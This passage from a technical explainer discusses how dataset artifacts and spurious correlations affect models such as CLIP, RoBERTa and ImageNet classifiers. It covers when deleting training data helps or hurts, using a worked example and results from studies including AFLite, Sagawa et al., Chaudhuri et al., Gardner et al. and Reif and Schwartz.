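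These experiments suggest that CLIP can recognise a sketch without a near-copy of it in the training data, but that the training data must include some sketches. The share of drawings that a web filter keeps will therefore affect scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, regardless of how filtering affects the model's use of artifacts.

### CounterAnimal and the training data

CounterAnimal, which compares models' performance on photographs of animals against common and uncommon backgrounds, comes closer to measuring reliance on an artifact. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* reports that every CLIP model it examined did at least five points worse on the uncommon backgrounds. The drop was about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp's data and about 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, a larger set selected with the same filtering network as DFN-2B. By comparison, it was 10.6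 points for the ViT-bigG/14 trained on LAION-2B.

The models trained on DataComp's data and DFN-5B are both smaller than the LAION-2B model, ViT-bigG/14, yet their drops are no larger. The choice of data may have helped, but ImageNet accuracy explains the pattern about as well. According to Fang and colleagues, the DataComp model scores 79.2% on ImageNet, the LAION-2B model 80.1% and the DFN-5B model 83.4%. The DataComp and LAION-2B models have nearly the same accuracy and drop, while the DFN-5B model has the highest accuracy and the smallest drop. The LAION-2B model may also be at a disadvantage because a LAION-trained model selected the photographs.

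This comparison is also not between filtered and unfiltered data, because LAION's creators had already filtered it by caption similarity. When Gadre and colleagues applied the LAION-2B filter to their own pool, it kept 10% of the pairs, which is stricter than the 15% kept for DFN-2B. The three datasets differ in filtering method and in the source of their pairs, and the models differ in size.

Because viewpoint and scale also contribute to the drops on CounterAnimal, *Concept Regions Matter* introduces COVAR, a benchmark that systematically varies such factors for each kind of object. The polar bear example suggests that caption-similarity filters might strengthen background artifacts. Testing this would require training the same CLIP model on a filtered set and on a random set of equal size from the same pool, then comparing the two models on a benchmark like COVAR.

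## Why removing data helps in some cases and hurts in others

Deleting training examples helps when the model learned mainly the artifact from them, and hurts when it also learned something it needed. A small invented dataset shows how deleting the same number of examples can help or hurt.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, two possible labels and two features. One feature is an artifact that matches the label in 900 examples and contradicts it in 100. The other is a real part of the task and matches the label in 85% of the examples, both where the artifact matches and where it doesn't. An artifact this strong is realistic, since word overlap gave the right label for about 89% of the MultiNLI pairs that McCoy and colleagues counted.

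A simple model can weight each feature by the log-odds that the feature is right. An artifact that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and a real feature that is right 85% of the time gets log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. Whenever the two disagree, the model predicts the label the artifact indicates, so the real feature never changes a prediction. On new data where the artifact is right only half the time, the model's accuracy is 50%.

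Deleting 800 of the 900 examples that agree with the artifact, chosen at random, leaves 100 examples where the artifact is right and 100 where it is wrong, so its weight is log(1) = 0. The real feature keeps its weight, and the model scores 85% on the new data. A random sample of 200 examples would have included about 180 that agree with the artifact, and the model would still have scored 50%.

Deleting only 334 examples would have been enough, because the model switches to the real feature once the artifact is right less than 85% of the time. Whether the switch improves accuracy depends on the new data. If the artifact is also right 90% of the time there, the unfiltered model scores 90% and the filtered one 85%.

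This filter was designed with knowledge of which feature was the artifact. A filter that can use both features and removes whatever is easy to predict would first delete the 765 examples in which both are right. To reach 800 deletions, it would then delete 35 of the 135 examples in which only the artifact is right. That would leave 100 examples where only the artifact is right, 85 where only the real feature is right, and 15 where neither is.

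| Training set | Artifact right | Real feature right | Accuracy on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| Random 200 | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| 800 agreeing examples deleted at random | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| 800 easiest examples deleted | 50% | 42.5% | 15% |

In the last row the artifact is perfectly balanced, but the real feature points to the wrong label more often than the right one, so the model learns to predict the opposite of what the real feature indicates. AFLite would probably not reverse the real feature like this, because it rescores the examples after each round. But rescoring pushes both features towards being uninformative, and the real one should stay informative.

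Deletion can also remove a rare pattern altogether. Suppose that only ten examples show that a dog is an animal, and all ten are among the 900 that agree with the artifact. Deleting 800 of the 900 at random leaves about one of the ten on average, with a 31% chance of leaving none. Keeping a random 200 examples from the full set instead lowers that chance to 11%. If the pattern also makes the label easy to predict, a filter for easy examples will probably delete all ten, and a model that has not learned the fact elsewhere will have no way to learn it.

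### Why large models may need deletion

Giving the 100 exceptions nine times as much weight in training, without deleting any data, would also have improved the simple model. This may not work for an overparameterised model, which is large enough to fit every training example. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains that such a model can reach zero training error by following one feature and memorising the examples that the feature gets wrong.

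In the worked example, following the artifact means memorising 100 examples, and following the real feature means memorising 150. If training favours the solution with less to memorise, the model will use the artifact. After the 800 random deletions from the agreeing group, the artifact still requires 100 memorised examples, but the real feature requires only 30.

Sagawa and colleagues make this argument precise for a linear model that has one artifact feature, one real feature and many noise features it can use to memorise individual examples. Training leads to the solution with the smallest weights w that fits all the data. For some constants γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃,

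using the artifact: ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ n_min / σ²

using the real feature: ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ n / σ²

where n is the number of examples, n_min is the number of exceptions to the artifact, and σ² is the size of the noise features. When exceptions are rare enough, the weights are smaller if the model uses the artifact.

Giving the exceptions more weight does not change the final boundary once this model can fit every example. Training then leads to the maximum-margin classifier, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The boundary depends on the positions of those examples and not on any example's weight, so deleting examples can move it.

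The proof needs extreme conditions, including at least 2,000 agreeing examples for every exception, but simulations with a 90% majority showed the same pattern. With reweighting, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest models had about 55%. On the CelebA photographs, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group error of 25.6% from a small reweighted model and 15.1% from a large model trained on a balanced 3.4% of the images. The two models had almost the same average error.

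Reweighting worked much better for large models when a strong penalty on large weights stopped them from fitting every example. The case for deleting data instead of reweighting it is therefore strongest for models that train until they fit every example.

### The effect of the most extreme examples

Even without memorisation, a large group can push the decision boundary towards a smaller group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) shows this using extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest and smallest values in a sample.

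If one class has 900 examples and another has 100, both normally distributed along a line, the most extreme example typically lies about 3.1 standard deviations from the centre of the larger class and about 2.3 from the centre of the smaller. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between the closest examples of the two classes, so it moves about 0.4 standard deviations towards the smaller class, which then has more errors. Deleting 800 examples from the larger class brings the boundary back to the middle.

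This does not happen if the examples are spread evenly over a fixed range. The outermost examples are then close to the edge of the range whether there are 100 examples or 900, so deleting data does not help.

With an artifact, the imbalance changes the direction of the boundary. The classifier comes to rely on the artifact if, apart from small correction terms,

X(p) − X(m) ≥ 2‖ψ‖,

where X(p) and X(m) are the typical extremes of a large group of p examples and a small group of m, and 2‖ψ‖ is the distance that the artifact puts between their centres. In that case the large group spreads so far that it surrounds the exceptions. They are no longer near the boundary and have no influence on it.

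To test the idea, Chaudhuri and colleagues fine-tuned a network on all of Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird, then retrained only its last layer on a balanced subset. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88%. The strongest features also had long-tailed distributions, as the theory requires. Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude only that the effect might contribute to the success of deleting data.

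### How well AFLite fits the theory

Le Bras and colleagues say the finding by Sagawa and colleagues is in line with AFLite's approach. But both theories assume that someone knows which group each example belongs to and deletes at random within the large groups. AFLite has no group labels and instead deletes the examples that are easiest to predict.

A model's mistakes can replace group labels if the model is weak enough. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained TinyBERT, a language model with 4 million parameters, on MultiNLI and examined 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the sentences shared at least five words. So at least 86% of these mistakes fit one of two well-known artifacts, although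 the model was given no information about either. These were its most confident mistakes, and its others may follow artifacts less closely.

TinyBERT relies almost entirely on word overlap. On HANS, it scored 99.8% on the entailment pairs and 0.4% on the others. AFLite used RoBERTa-large, which is far stronger, so the pairs that are easy for it will include many that require real inference. AFLite is therefore more like the filter in the last row of the worked example.

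Le Bras and colleagues filtered data with different models, and their results suggest what a stronger filter adds. They tested each filtered set with a classifier that uses only the association between single words and labels, and with RoBERTa models that saw either the hypothesis alone or both sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | All of SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with RoBERTa |
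|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations only | 54.5 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 78.9 | 62.6 |

Filtering with the older ESIM model removed as much of the word-level signal as filtering with RoBERTa did. Compared with ESIM, RoBERTa filtering lowered the hypothesis-only score by another 5 points and the score with both sentences by another 16. Part of that 16-point drop may come from removing artifacts that involve both sentences, and part from removing real inferences that were easy for RoBERTa or from leaving a larger share of doubtful labels. A weaker filter might therefore keep more of what a model needs to learn, but Le Bras and colleagues used only the RoBERTa filter in their out-of-distribution tests for NLI.

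The theories also assume that the groups differ only in the artifact. In real data, the exceptions may contain more wrong labels, since a wrong label often contradicts the usual cue. If 20 of the 100 exceptions in the worked example are mislabelled and no other examples are, deleting 800 of the other examples raises the share of wrong labels from 2% to 10%. Random deletion within groups at least does not selectively keep the examples with the most doubtful labels. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that random deletion gave better worst-group accuracy than keeping the hardest images in each group.

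RoBERTa also probably does not fit every training example during a few epochs of fine-tuning. In the cartography experiments, it assigned some SNLI labels a low probability throughout training. If it does not fit every example, the argument that only deletion can help does not apply, and reducing the influence of easy examples should help too.

Sanh and colleagues trained BERT using product of experts, with TinyBERT as the small model. BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailment pairs rose from 26.7% to 56.4%, while its accuracy on the entailment pairs fell from 98.1% to 81.1%. Without deleting any data or using a list of artifacts, the method raised overall accuracy on HANS by about 6 points, though accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 3 points.

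Both approaches need exceptions to the artifact in the training data. In another experiment, Sanh and colleagues gave 20,000 MultiNLI hypotheses a prefix that usually revealed the label. Product of experts made BERT rely on the prefix less, but the model's accuracy still fell as the prefix became right in nearly every case. Likewise, if the worked example had only five exceptions, deleting examples to balance the artifact would leave only ten.

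### Whether every single-word correlation is an artifact

Filtering assumes that some correlations are accidental and others are part of the task. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, reject this distinction for single words. They argue that in a test of language understanding, no word should predict the label by itself. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader also considers negation and sarcasm, and would not judge a review by that word. For any feature x and any of k labels y, they therefore require

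p(y | x) = 1/k.

They also explain why ordinary data collection fails this requirement. Suppose there are two labels, and a person writing examples rejects a fraction r of those that combine a certain word with one of the labels. The probability of the other label given the word is then

p = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.1, p is 0.526, which looks harmless. The z-statistic that Wu and colleagues use in their filter would be about 0.5 for 100 examples with the word, well within chance, but about 5.3 for 10,000. More data from the same writers therefore makes the bias easier to detect but does not remove it.

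Models respond to correlations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. Its probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. A single word is an unusual input, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

By this standard, dataset cartography improves the data. Gardner and colleagues balanced the labels, then compared SNLI's ambiguous examples with a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous examples had far fewer words with a significant link to a label, and this was true of weak links as well as strong ones. But they find it unsatisfying to delete a whole example because of one word. A filter could, for instance, remove "nobody" from SNLI almost completely.

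Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough. In their example, a training set has four reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and it will then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good".

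Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but it can also remove what the model is supposed to learn. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs would require every combination to occur equally often with both labels, which would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing all combinations up to the length of the longest text removes every signal. Filtering with stronger and stronger models risks the same result.

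Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balancing is desirable. Most texts leave out much of the context, so people fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model that has unlearned these defaults can't do this. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes. They suggest training on more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, or letting models decline to answer when the context is unclear.

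The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues want to measure linguistic competence, and they accept that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who just wants to sort film reviews. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that filtering removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. In practice, someone training a model needs to know whether a correlation will hold in the data the model will be used on. In the worked example, deletion helped only if the artifact predicted the correct label less than 85% of the time in that data.

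Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue against filtering on the grounds that models soon scored well on filtered datasets. The best score rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely next sentence, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. They attribute this to models finding subtler correlations. But scores would also rise if models got better at the task, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

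### Training on the artifact on purpose

If filtering can never remove every artifact, it may only make the remaining ones harder to study. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) therefore propose strengthening the artifacts in the training set when evaluating models. They remove the training examples that contradict the artifacts and test the model on examples of that kind. A model that does well on this test must have learned more than the artifacts.

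They identify the contradicting examples in three ways:

- Cartography selects the examples that a smaller RoBERTa finds hardest to learn.
- The partial-input method selects those that a model finds hardest when it sees only the hypothesis.
- The minority method groups examples that a model represents similarly, then selects those whose label differs from the most common one in their group.

Each method keeps 79% of the MultiNLI training pairs. The table shows RoBERTa-large's percentage accuracy on the ordinary validation set and on the contradicting examples that each method finds in that set.

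| Training data | Ordinary | Cartography | Partial input | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of MultiNLI | 90.4 | 59.9 | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| Random 79% | 90.3 | 59.5 | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| 79% without contradicting examples | 88.4 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 50.5 |

Removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference. Removing the contradicting fifth lowered accuracy on similar test examples by 8 to 21 points, but ordinary accuracy by only 2. The selection method may have added to the drop, since it was used to pick both the removed training examples and those test examples. The cartography column probably also contains many wrong labels.

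These results support half of the argument for filtering. They show that models need examples that contradict the artifacts, but not that examples consistent with the artifacts do harm. When Reif and Schwartz put some of the contradicting examples back, a small number helped a great deal, but further gains required many more. If a dataset already has enough contradicting examples, deleting the others may help little.

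### Whether pretraining explains the difference between NLI and ImageNet

Models trained on AFLite's subset of SNLI did better on HANS than models trained on the full dataset, while models trained on its subset of ImageNet did much worse on ImageNet-A. Le Bras and colleagues suggest pretraining as one reason, but did not test it. In the worked example, RoBERTa has probably learned from ordinary text that a dog is an animal, so it loses little when a filter deletes the pairs that show this. EfficientNet was trained from scratch and had to learn what a dog looks like from the images that remained.

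The successes on Waterbirds are consistent with this explanation. Sagawa and colleagues used image features from a pretrained network. Chaudhuri and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which was then trained on all the Waterbirds images before its last layer was retrained. The features therefore came from plentiful data, and the small balanced subset only had to teach the model which of them to use.

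Other results show that pretraining is neither necessary nor sufficient for filtering to help. İnce and colleagues trained models from scratch on COGS, and those trained on the hardest third of the data still did better than those trained on the full dataset. CLIP models trained from scratch also improved a lot with filtering, although the filters mostly removed bad captions from a very large pool. But when Bishnu and Gondoputro trained DistilRoBERTa, a pretrained model, on the hardest third of SNLI, its accuracy fell sharply.

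Stronger pretraining also doesn't always reduce the accuracy lost from training on less data. When Le Bras and colleagues cut SNLI to a random 92,000 pairs, accuracy on the ordinary development set fell by 4.3 points for RoBERTa, 3.7 for BERT and 2.7 for ESIM, an older model with pretrained word vectors. On HANS's lexical overlap pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by over 30 points when it was trained on a random third of SNLI, so its pretraining was not enough to handle those pairs without plenty of task data.

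The comparison between SNLI and ImageNet cannot isolate the effect of pretraining because too many other things differ. The filtered SNLI set has far more examples per label, and HANS tests for one known shortcut, whereas ImageNet-A mixes many sources of difficulty.

To test directly whether pretraining explains the difference, researchers could train an image model on all of ImageNet, on AFLite's subset and on a random subset of the same size, once from scratch and once from pretrained weights, keeping everything else the same. If it does, the performance gap between the full dataset and AFLite's subset should shrink or reverse with pretrained weights, and by more than the gap between the full dataset and the random subset. The pretraining data would have to exclude ImageNet, or the model would already have learned from the removed images. It should also contain few photographs like those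 in ImageNet-A, which rules out most large web collections.
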